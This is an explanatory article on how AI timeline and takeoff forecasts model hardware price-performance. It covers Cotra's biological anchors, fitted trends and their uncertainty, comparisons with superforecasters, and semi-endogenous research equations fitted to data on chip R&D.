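# Fixed trend or product of investment: how AI timeline and takeoff models treat hardware progress

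## What a hardware assumption does in an AI forecast

Forecasting models of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI will reach some level of ability and how quickly it will improve from there. Many of them base these estimates on computation. Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over data, and more operations have fairly predictably produced better models. This lets a forecaster turn a vague question, such as when machines will do most human work, into a numerical one. A 2022 guide by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes how a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra does this. The forecast estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, then the year in which somebody could afford it.

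Which training runs a developer can afford depends partly on computer chips. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, a developer with a fixed budget can eventually afford a run that is too expensive today. If chips stop improving, the developer needs a bigger budget or better algorithms. So every forecast based on when training runs become affordable contains an assumption about hardware, even if it is only a single growth rate.

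### From dollars to effective compute

The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures a computer's speed. Price-performance, written H, is how many FLOP a dollar of hardware buys.

Nvidia's H100 was the chip behind much of the AI build-out of 2023. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that links AI development to the wider economy, puts the chip's price at about $30,000 and its speed at about 10^15 FLOP/s. Over a year, which has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, the chip can do roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 10^18 FLOP per dollar of purchase price. This figure holds for small orders. Companies that fill a data centre also pay for cooling, power, fast links between the chips and specialised staff. When orders grow worldwide at the same time, they strain the chip supply chain,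 and each further unit of computation costs more.

A forecast can count hardware spending as the purchase price of the chips or as the value that a run uses up, as long as its price-performance figure follows the same convention. Suppose a developer buys 10,000 H100s for $300 million and runs them at peak speed for 100 days. That comes to about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, though real runs reach only part of a chip's peak speed. The developer still owns the chips afterwards, so the run cost less than $300 million. *GATE* assumes that computing hardware loses around 30% of its capacity a year to failure and obsolescence, which makes 100 days of use worth about $25 million. At that rate, a dollar buys some 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP over the chip's life.

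With that settled, the size of a training run is simple accounting. Write M for the money spent on it:

training compute = M × H

Better algorithms then stretch each operation further. If S is algorithmic efficiency, the number of old-style operations that one operation is now worth, then

effective compute = M × H × S

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this as two successive conversions: price-performance turns dollars into operations, and algorithmic efficiency turns operations into performance. Their figures allow a rough check. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, roughly a 200-fold fall. Over those four years, price-performance that doubles every two years gives a factor of 4, and algorithms that halve the required compute every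 nine months give a factor of about 40. Multiplying the two gives a fall of about 160-fold, which is close to the observed one given that the trends come from different periods. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracks the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, reverses this calculation, dividing the yearly fall in cost by the yearly hardware gain to isolate what algorithms contributed.

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add, as Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes it:

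g(effective compute) = g(M) + g(H) + g(S)

Current estimates of growth in training costs, chip performance per dollar and training compute are roughly consistent. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, shows the cost of frontier training runs growing 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar growing 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these rates gives an expected growth in training compute of about 5.2-fold a year. The measured rate, over the longer period since 2020, is 5-fold a year.

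Spending currently accounts for most of the growth in training runs, so the hardware assumption matters little in short forecasts. At those two rates, a training run 1,000 times larger than today's is a little over four years away. It would take five and a half years if price-performance stayed fixed, and about 17 years if spending stayed fixed and only chips improved. But spending has to slow at some point, because growth of 3.5-fold a year would turn a $1 billion run into one of more than $500 billion in five years. Longer forecasts therefore depend more on H and S.

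The identity holds by definition, so it doesn't show what causes what, and its factors affect one another. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, pointed out that faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments in a given time, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. Chips also run the finished AI systems, so the number of chips affects how many copies can work at once. A change in the assumed path of H can therefore affect the forecast through the size of training runs, the speed of algorithm research and the number of working AIs. A modeller who changes H and holds everything else fixed will capture only part of that effect.

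### Four ways to supply the hardware path

Economists distinguish three ways a model can treat a quantity such as hardware progress. An exogenous quantity is set outside the model, and nothing inside the model can change it. An endogenous quantity depends on other things in the model. A semi-endogenous quantity does too, but each gain takes more input than the last, so growth at a steady rate requires an input that keeps growing. Economists model research this way because new ideas seem to get harder to find. In such a model, a research staff of constant size still makes progress, but more and more slowly.

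The simplest treatment of hardware is a fixed trend. The forecaster measures how fast price-performance rose in the past and extends the line, as Cotra did with a price of computation that halves about every 2.5 years and eventually levels off. Some forecasters fix the whole supply of compute, without separating chips from budgets. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa at an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compute growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then ever more slowly, down to 1.25-fold a year in 2058. In the median simulation AI performs 99% of AI research by 2032, but compute in 2033 is the same as it would have been if AI had performed none of that research. Kwa acknowledges that the model omits feedback through the wider economy. This omission helps keep the model small, with eight parameters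 against 33 in the one it simplifies.

In *GATE*, the growth rate of price-performance instead depends on spending on chip research and on how much chips have already improved, and it slows as chips approach a physical limit. The money comes from a simulated economy, so economic growth from AI also funds better chips. *GATE* measures this research in dollars and does not separate human from machine work.

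In other models, AI performs part of the hardware research itself. In Davidson's model, AI takes over a growing share of the tasks in chip research as it improves, so better chips help to train the AI that helps to design the next chips. Mild versions of this loop already exist. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better chips powering better chip-design tools. The difference would be how much of the work machines take over from people. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes this chip-technology loop from a software loop and a chip-production loop. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first and chip production last. It also expects the software loop to have the shortest delays and the chip-production loop the longest, because increasing production requires new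 factories. A model that treats all three as a single "AI improving AI" loop will get these delays wrong.

A model can also hold the compute stock constant. The compute stock is all the AI chips installed at a given time, measured by the computation they can do in a year. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that the largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, which is nearly 5 × 10^28 FLOP a year at peak speed. Holding the world's or a company's stock constant lets forecasters examine how far better software alone could go. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did this in the takeoff model behind *AI 2027*, its scenario of April 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the constant stock with one that grows over time. The group reports that this change lowered the probability of very fast and very slow outcomes. Very slow outcomes became less likely because a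 growing stock keeps progress going when software progress starts to fizzle, whereas nothing can revive it in a model without new chips. The newer model still leaves out AI's contribution to chip research. Partly for that reason, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, estimates a somewhat faster takeoff than the model does.

Whether to treat hardware progress as a fixed trend or a product of investment depends on an old question in the economics of innovation. On the demand-pull view, innovation follows sales, so chip companies spend more on research and improve their chips faster when AI developers buy more of them. On the technology-push view, innovation follows advances in physics, materials and manufacturing, which a few good years of sales do little to speed up. If technology-push is mostly right, a fixed trend is adequate, because time is a decent proxy for the causes of progress.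 If demand-pull is mostly right, hardware progress depends on the AI boom itself, and so does any forecast that uses it. Both views may be partly true, since sales may determine how much is spent on research while scientific opportunity determines how much each dollar achieves. A semi-endogenous equation can represent both effects. Brundage raised the same issue when he wrote that a dynamic model of AI progress needs either time or some measure of effort as its input. Past data do not easily settle which view is right, because when research budgets grow steadily, a curve drawn against time and a curve drawn against effort fit about equally well. The curves diverge when effort suddenly jumps or stalls.

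### Timelines, takeoff and pauses

Forecasters use these models mainly to estimate timelines and takeoff speed. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a defined level of ability. Takeoff speed is the time between AI that can do a modest share of human work and AI that can do nearly all of it. Davidson measures it from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do 100%, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. The AI Futures Project measures from a later point, when AI can do all of a leading developer's coding, to superintelligence, so a three-year takeoff means something different in each model.

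Hardware progress affects timelines and takeoff speed differently. At the current rate, price-performance would rise more than 50-fold over a ten-year timeline but only by half over a one-year takeoff, and much of that smaller gain would come from chips not yet installed. A fixed trend can therefore matter a great deal for the date and hardly at all for the speed of a fast takeoff. Hardware progress would matter during a short takeoff only if AI accelerated it well beyond its trend, which a fixed trend rules out by assumption.

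The choice of hardware assumption affects policy most directly in the case of a pause, meaning a halt or cap on training frontier AI models. Other uses of chips may continue. For example, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes a pause in which all of a lab's compute serves customers from one in which the compute taken off capability research goes to safety research. The worry about pauses is overhang, which is computation that becomes affordable or available during the pause and that developers can use as soon as it ends.

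Gan, an economist, assumes that compute grows at a constant exogenous rate, doubling every six months. At full speed, a lab in his model puts half of its compute into capability research. If the lab waits a year, its compute quadruples, so it needs only one eighth of the new total to match its original research compute. It can then follow its original path exactly one year late, which frees three eighths of its compute for safety research. Gan counts this as a benefit of waiting. The same growth would also create an overhang, because a lab under no obligation to hold back could put half of its compute into capability research and restart with four times the research compute it had before.

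Both readings rely on compute growing at its usual rate through the pause. Gan's model assumes this by making compute depend only on time. Suppose instead that the pause discouraged chip orders and investment in better chips, so that compute only doubled during the year and then returned to its old growth rate. The lab would need a quarter of its compute to retrace the path, which leaves less for safety, and a lab that chose to race would restart with twice its former research compute instead of four times.

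An endogenous model can show hardware progress slowing during a pause in frontier training, but it need not. If AI does part of the chip research, a pause also delays the AI systems that would have done more of it. A model that holds the compute stock constant has no hardware overhang, by assumption. Researchers disagree about how large a real overhang would be, and much depends on who is buying the chips. If customers keep paying for AI services during the pause, chipmakers keep most of their sales and most of their incentive to invest, so improvement in price-performance may barely slow even in a model with strong demand-pull.

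## Fitting and extrapolating a price-performance trend

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is the landmark forecast built on a fixed hardware trend. TAI, or transformative AI, is an AI model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast defines its whole hardware path with three numbers.

### From a compute requirement to a date

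Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model using 2020 algorithms. Nobody had trained one, so she based her estimates on biology. Epoch AI lists the six resulting "anchors" and the weight she gave each.

| Anchor | What it uses as a guide | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
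| Short-horizon network | Brain-scale neural network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
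| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that every anchor is far too low. A network's horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network helped, and Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

The second half of the model estimates what a developer can afford in each year by multiplying spending on the largest training run (M), hardware price-performance (H) and algorithmic progress (S). Spending starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles about every two years until it reaches 1% of the output of the largest national economy, then grows with that economy at 3% a year. Algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every two to three and a half years. The probability that TAI is affordable in a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below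 the product of the three factors.

In 2047, for example, a dollar buys about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP. With US output of about $21 trillion in 2020, the cap allows a run of about $470 billion. If algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years from 2025, each operation does the work of about 450 operations in 2025. The product of these three figures is just under 4 × 10^34 FLOP, slightly more than the median of the medium-horizon anchor. Over the whole distribution, Cotra's inputs give a probability of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She rounded her median date to 2050.

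### The hardware input and its ceiling

Cotra's hardware path starts at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025 (in 2020 dollars). It assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar.

The halving time is a compromise between two historical trends. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* summarizes Cotra's reasoning. Price-performance had improved more slowly from 2008 to 2018 than before, and Cotra thought the slowdown probably reflected diminishing returns in chipmaking. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of hardware technology, so she was unwilling to extend the slower trend over several more decades. A technical adviser also told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip improved on its predecessor by enough to suggest a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years, compared with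 3.5 years for the slower trend.

She also built up an estimate from foreseeable improvements, which Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises. More efficient transistors would contribute a factor of 3. Designing chips for deep learning would contribute a factor of 6, about 3 from more efficient communication within the chip and 2 from shorter number formats. Three further factors of 2 depend on chip designs stabilising. Manufacturers could then spread research costs over longer production runs, buyers could keep chips for longer, and larger volumes would lower costs. Multiplied together, these factors give a 144-fold improvement in about 20 years, equivalent to a doubling every 2.8 years. Her trend gives a 256-fold improvement over the same period, so the foreseeable improvements cover most of it. The last three factors imply that if chip design stalled, prices would keep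 falling for some time afterwards.

The ceiling allows about six more orders of magnitude of improvement, half as many as the previous 60 years had brought. Heim describes all three of Cotra's affordability inputs as logistic curves, which grow at a constant rate at first and flatten as they approach a maximum. For hardware, the standard form of such a curve is

H(t) = H_max / [1 + (H_max/H_0 − 1) × 2^(−t/2.5)]

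where t is the number of years after 2025, H_0 the starting level and H_max the ceiling. The ceiling is 2.5 million times the starting level, a little over 21 doublings, so an unbounded trend would reach it in 2078. The logistic curve is indistinguishable from that trend for decades. It is 0.04% lower in 2050, 30% lower in 2075 and half as high in 2078. By 2100 the unbounded trend is 430 times higher.

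In this form the ceiling has almost no effect on the median date, but it does limit the largest anchors. Spending 1% of US output in 2100 on one run would buy about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, which is short of the long-horizon median and far short of the evolution median unless better algorithms make up the difference.

A ceiling doesn't determine how price-performance approaches it. With the same start, initial growth rate and maximum, a modeller could let growth slow in proportion to the orders of magnitude already used up. Price-performance would then rise 12.5-fold by 2035 instead of 16-fold, and about 250-fold by 2050 instead of 1,024-fold. Modellers who add a physical limit should therefore report both the limit and the path they assume towards it.

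Cotra described her hardware numbers as "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her estimates, since she had neither interviewed hardware experts nor read the industry's technical forecasts. She considered the path plausible to about 2040 and unclear after that, and she expected that new technologies such as optical computing would eventually break through the ceiling.

In 2022 she raised the starting level to 3.8 × 10^18, nearly ten times her original figure. She had used Nvidia's V100 as her reference chip, but the A100 did two to three times as much computation per dollar. Large companies also paid two to three times less than the rental price she had assumed, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's peak speed, up from a third. Multiplied together, these corrections give a factor of 6 to 13.5. They all concern the price of computation at the time of her original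 estimate, which a forecaster might expect to be easier to estimate than future prices.

### Choices in fitting a trend

If price-performance doubles every d years, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/d) a year and 2^(n/d) over n years. Ignoring the ceiling, Cotra's halving time gives four doublings from 2025 to 2035, or 16 times as many FLOP per dollar. That is 1.32-fold growth a year, while a slightly higher rate of 1.37-fold compounds to about 23 times over the same period. A training run that costs $1 billion in 2025 would cost $62 million in 2035 at the first rate and $43 million at the second. Choosing the rate is harder than extrapolating from it, because several reasonable ways of measuring it give very different answers.

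The choice of chips affects even the estimated level of price-performance. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* adds a 2023 AMD gaming card to a long-run chart. The card cost $270 and offered 21.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or about 8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, more than twice the figure for a $30,000 H100. But it lacks the memory and fast links between chips that a large training run needs. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* used 470 graphics processors from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* covers 24 chips built for AI. These are closer to what AI developers buy, though the series starts only in 2023.

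A chip can usually do more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits, so the number format affects the trend too. Epoch's older study counted 32-bit operations throughout. The newer one multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers shows no gain. Cotra counted such a gain as a factor of 2 from moving to 8-bit numbers. A modeller who adopts Epoch's newer rate has to decide whether to include shorter formats in H, in S or in neither, without counting the gain twice.

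Rental prices include electricity, the data centre and the cloud company's markup, which makes them convenient for pricing a single training run. But a public rental price can be far from what a large buyer pays. Cotra used a price of about $1 an hour, which missed such discounts. Purchase prices avoid that problem but require an assumption about how long a chip stays useful. Epoch AI uses purchase prices for the chip or module without the rest of the server, and adjusts them for inflation. Prices for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips include the seller's margin, so a change in margins changes the measured trend even if the technology does not change.

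Older records show how much the estimated trend depends on the period. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* finds that price-performance grew tenfold roughly every four years over a quarter of a century, but more slowly in the years up to 2017. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, analyzing general-purpose processors, found a tenfold gain every 7.7 years in FLOPS per dollar and every 5.6 years in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) per dollar. Growth in MIPS per dollar slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, then accelerated to a tenfold gain every 3.5 years.

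A forecaster must also choose between the price-performance of the average chip sold and that of the best chip available. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on chips bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, according to Epoch AI, while a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 3.6 × 10^12. The average suits a model of the whole industry's purchases. A model of one developer's largest training run should use the price-performance that developer can get in bulk, which may be closer to the best chip's if the developer designs its own chips.

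Epoch AI's latest estimate is that price-performance, averaged over spending on AI chips, has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. That is a doubling time of 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3). The estimate comes from only 12 quarters of sales and depends heavily on one change of chip generation. Price-performance rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The confidence interval measures only how well a steady trend fits those quarters, so it doesn't cover all the uncertainty about how fast chips will improve over the next decade.

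Still, a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Epoch calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times more cost-effective than the P100 was at its launch in 2016, which is an improvement of about 49% a year over nine years. Two chips are weak evidence for a trend, but this comparison spans several generations.

Modelers also choose what kind of curve to fit. An exponential trend has a constant doubling time, whereas *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* fits a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking and had reached 0.93 years by 2023. The table shows the gain each of these rates would produce over ten years if its doubling time stayed constant.

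| Basis of the rate | Doubling time (years) | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 2.5 | 16 times |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, FLOPS per dollar | 2.3 | 20 times |
| Growth of 1.37-fold a year | 2.2 | 23 times |
| Epoch AI, AI chips since 2023 | 1.7 (1.4–2.3) | 54 times (22–160) |
| AI Impacts, quarter-century trend | 1.2 | 320 times |
| Super-exponential curve, held at its 2023 rate | 0.93 | 1,700 times |

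Epoch's interval alone spans about a factor of seven. A forecaster who enters only the central figure hides that uncertainty from anyone who uses the forecast.

### How the forecast fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast various risks. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Some questions resembled the inputs to Cotra's model closely enough for Hadshar to put the answers into it. About 31 superforecasters answered each of these questions.

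| Input or result | Cotra | XPT superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 for 2025, later 3.8 × 10^18 | 7 × 10^17 for 2024 |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
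| Chance that TAI is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the median date moves to about 2090. Spending growth accounts for more of this shift than any other input. From 2025 to 2050, the slower hardware trend gives a 70-fold gain, compared with about 1,000-fold under Cotra's trend. But spending that doubles every 8.4 years grows only 8-fold in that time, and it starts from a much smaller training run.

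Differences in the hardware questions explain part of the gap. The tournament asked about the retail price of a widely used processor at launch, which excludes bulk discounts and gains specific to machine learning. One team also reported that five of its eight forecasters had used outdated figures and had predicted future prices worse than those already available. By 2023, Epoch's estimate of current price-performance was outside the tournament's 90% interval for 2024, and one training run had already cost more than the superforecasters' median for that year. The superforecasters put the probability of TAI by 2070 at 3.75%, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%, so their hardware and spending forecasts do not measure what they believed about TAI itself.

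In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of Davidson's model, which extends Cotra's framework, with Epoch's figures for 2020 to 2025. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports the results and applies most of them to Cotra as well. Both forecasters came close on growth in spending and in FLOP per dollar, but neither accounted for training runs getting longer. Their biggest error was on algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the roughly 30% they expected.

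According to Alexander, the two forecasts had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, against 10.7-fold in Epoch's data, combining 3.6-fold growth in compute with 3-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency. If the forecast total included 1.3-fold growth from algorithms, the remaining growth in compute was about 2.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms then account for roughly three quarters of the shortfall, and spending, hardware and run length account for the rest. Replacing Cotra's 1.32-fold hardware growth with Epoch's current 1.49-fold would close only about a tenth of the gap. This split is approximate, and it relies on Alexander's figure of 3.6 for both the forecast growth in effective compute and the measured growth in compute.

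Cotra's original model also started from the wrong level of FLOP per dollar, an error that she corrected in 2022 and that scoring growth rates alone misses. In that model, a tenfold shortfall in FLOP per dollar is equivalent to losing about two and a half years of combined progress while spending is still doubling every two years, and almost four years once spending has hit its cap. Chips sold at the end of 2025 can be used to check the correction roughly. If they run at half their peak speed and lose 30% of their capacity a year, a dollar buys about 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP over a chip's life, before the costs of running a data centre, which is close to her revised figure. Hadshar, using a different Epoch estimate, had already judged the revised figure inaccurate in 2023, so the result depends partly on how one counts a chip's useful life.

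When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, its estimate for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the framework was sound and one input was badly wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the compute requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Crox's exercise can't settle that dispute because it covers only measured inputs, and nobody yet knows how much compute artificial general intelligence needs. The shift does show how sensitive the model is to its growth rates. The 2030 date agrees with current opinion, but that is weak evidence that it is right.

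### What a fixed trend can and cannot do

A fixed trend needs a starting level, a rate and, for long horizons, a ceiling. A modeller can estimate the starting level and rate from published prices without knowing how much chip companies spend on research or how productive that research is. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and the record covers decades of steep improvement through several changes of technology. Cotra's growth rate held up fairly well over five years in which AI spending rose sharply.

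The same record contains slow decades and fast ones, and a fitted trend can't predict when one will give way to the other. Alexander quotes a related criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Hobbhahn thought the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for inputs such as the halving time of compute prices, instead of distributions that change over time. Modellers can easily fix this by drawing the doubling time from a range, letting it change during a run, and drawing the starting level separately, since errors in the starting level and the doubling time have different causes.

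The blogger Nostalgebraist criticised Cotra's model for resting largely on the assumption that Moore's Law continues. Strictly, Moore's Law is the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, and Heim notes that performance can rise much faster than that when designers specialise a chip for one kind of work. Specialisation can therefore keep price-performance growing while transistor progress slows. The historical trend thus combines very different kinds of gains, some of which designers can make only once.

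The steady trend also depended on conditions that the model leaves out, including growing research effort and chips that were still far from their physical limits. If those conditions change, a modeller using a fixed trend has to notice and adjust the rate by hand. Wider distributions can represent uncertainty about the rate, but in every draw price-performance still depends only on the date, even if AI developers buy ten times as many chips or stop buying them.

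## Making price-performance depend on research effort

In a semi-endogenous model, price-performance depends on research effort rather than on the date. Charles Jones introduced the standard equation in 1995 to describe economic growth, and economists have since applied it to particular technologies, including computer hardware.

### The equation, term by term

Let R be research effort, the quantity of labour and other inputs that goes into improving chips. The equation is

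growth rate of H = θ × R^λ × H^(−β)

where the growth rate is proportional, (1/H) × dH/dt.

The scale factor θ (theta) converts units of research into a growth rate. Its value depends on the units of R and H, and modellers normally choose it so that today's effort yields today's growth rate.

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how strongly growth responds to research effort at a given moment. Doubling effort doubles the growth rate of price-performance if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5. Economists often expect a value below 1, because teams working at the same time duplicate one another's results.

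The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns. If β is 0.2, each doubling of price-performance cuts the growth rate by 13% unless effort rises. With λ at 1, effort has to rise 15% per doubling to keep the growth rate constant, so after ten doublings it has to be four times its original level.

A fixed trend is a special case of this equation. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) note in *Estimating Idea Production* that setting λ and β to zero gives exogenous growth, because the right-hand side reduces to the constant θ. If λ is 1 and β is zero, a constant number of researchers produces steady growth forever, as in Paul Romer's 1990 model. In the semi-endogenous case, both exponents are above zero.

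Some papers write the equation for the absolute gain per year instead of the growth rate, which changes the exponent on the technology from −β to 1 − β. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use this form for AI algorithms. Under constant effort, the growth rate falls if the exponent is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Reviewing earlier estimates, they find an exponent below 1 for traditional industries, including semiconductors. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use a semi-endogenous model of several linked research sectors, with AI as one of the research inputs.

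### The steady path

Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate g_R. For price-performance to grow at a constant rate g_H as well, the product R^λ × H^(−β) has to stay constant. The first factor rises at the rate λ × g_R and the second falls at the rate β × g_H, so the two rates have to be equal:

λ × g_R = β × g_H

g_H = (λ/β) × g_R = r × g_R

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research. If r is 5 and effort grows 7% a year, price-performance grows 35% a year. The scale factor θ drops out of the long-run growth rate, so a one-off increase in effort raises the level of price-performance, but only faster growth in effort permanently raises its growth rate.

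Solving the equation shows that H^β rises in proportion to accumulated R^λ. If λ is 1 and the starting level is small enough to ignore, doubling cumulative effort doubles H^β, so H doubles 1/β times. Because 1/β equals r in this case, r is also the number of times H doubles when cumulative effort doubles.

Price-performance moves towards the steady path from wherever it starts. If it is growing faster than r × g_R, diminishing returns build up faster than effort can offset them, and growth slows. Near the steady path, the gap in growth rates closes at the rate λ × g_R, so with λ at 1 and effort growing 7% a year, halving the gap takes about ten years. A forecast covering the next decade should therefore simulate the whole equation. The shortcut g_H = r × g_R can be badly wrong if growth in effort has recently sped up or slowed down.

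### Estimating the returns to chip research

The best-known estimate for chips comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* studies research productivity in several parts of the economy and uses Moore's Law to measure the output of chip research. If the number of transistors doubles every two years, it grows 35% a year with continuous compounding, or 41% from one year to the next. The paper takes the nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart as evidence of constant growth, and assumes 35% throughout rather than estimating a separate rate for each year.

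Research effort was harder to measure. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017, working-paper version) started with the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. Conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung also do research on other products, so the team used patents to estimate how much of their research concerned semiconductors. They then divided each year's spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is roughly the number of skilled workers that the industry's R&D budget could have hired.

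By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. Dividing the growth rates gives

r = 35 / 6.8 ≈ 5

and, if λ is 1, β = 1/r ≈ 0.2. Counting doublings gives the same answer. At one doubling every two years, transistor numbers doubled about 21.5 times in those 43 years, while an 18-fold rise in effort is about 4.2 doublings.

The paper describes the same result as an 18-fold fall in research productivity, since each researcher in 2014 contributed one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as a researcher in 1971. Its estimates imply that diminishing returns are less steep in chip research than in the US economy as a whole, for which β is 3.4, many times the figure for chips. Research productivity fell quickly in chips because the industry expanded its research so fast, and the paper suggests it did so because demand for better chips was growing so quickly.

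The estimate depends on whose research is counted. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions of research effort. With transistor growth held at 35%, the growth rates they report imply the following values of r and β.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r | β if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor research only, judged by patents | 8 times | 4.8% | 7.3 | 0.14 |
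| The same, with conglomerates and memory-chip makers at half weight | 11 times | 5.6% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Baseline | 18 times | 6.8% | 5.1 | 0.19 |
| All research at chip firms, with conglomerates and memory-chip makers at half weight | 26 times | 7.6% | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| Intel only | 347 times | 13.6% | 2.6 | 0.39 |

The blog Nintil criticises the chip result for depending so heavily on this choice, above all on the treatment of Intel. But the Intel row is the least informative. Intel was a young company in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so its growth mostly reflects a start-up becoming a giant. Measuring effort by the R&D of AI-chip designers alone creates a similar problem, because a new field's research budget starts small and can grow much faster than the wider research it depends on. Without the Intel row, r ranges from about 4.6 to 7.3, which represents these data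 more fairly than a single value of 5.

### Why past data fit both models

When research effort grows 6.8% a year and r is about 5, the research equation produces exactly the same curve as a fixed trend of 35%. More years of data showing the same pattern would therefore not help to choose between the equation and the fixed trend.

The same problem affects λ and β. Erdil and colleagues show that when effort and technology both grow exponentially, the data determine only the ratio r. Many pairs of exponents then fit equally well, including λ = 1 with β = 0.2 and λ = 0.5 with β = 0.1. Real series fluctuate, but often too little to separate the two exponents. In the data that Bloom and colleagues used for the whole US economy, research effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of observations provide about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent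 observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that research effort had no effect.

They ran that test on the whole economy, not on chips, but argue that a similar criticism applies to the other cases in the study. The problem is worse for chips, because the study assumes a constant growth rate for transistors. A series with a constant growth rate can't show whether growth responds to effort.

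Computer chess provides more varied data. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose volunteers test proposed changes on a shared platform. They measured effort by the number of tests per day, which tracked the program's efficiency less closely than research tracked productivity in the US data. They could therefore estimate both exponents (λ ≈ 0.39, β ≈ 0.48, r ≈ 0.83) and reject the hypothesis of no effect (p = 0.004). Dividing the growth rates would have given an r of 2.4, almost three times as high. The r of 5 for chips comes from the same kind of division. That method is more reliable for chips if chip research grew more smoothly than chess testing, but the chess result is a good reason not to treat 5 as precise.

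The models diverge when research effort departs from its trend. The table shows each model's gain in price-performance over ten years, using rounded growth rates of 35% for price-performance and 7% for effort.

| Research effort over the next ten years | Fixed trend | λ = 1, β = 0.2 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 7% a year | 33 times | 33 times | 33 times |
| Stays at today's level | 33 times | 14 times | 20 times |
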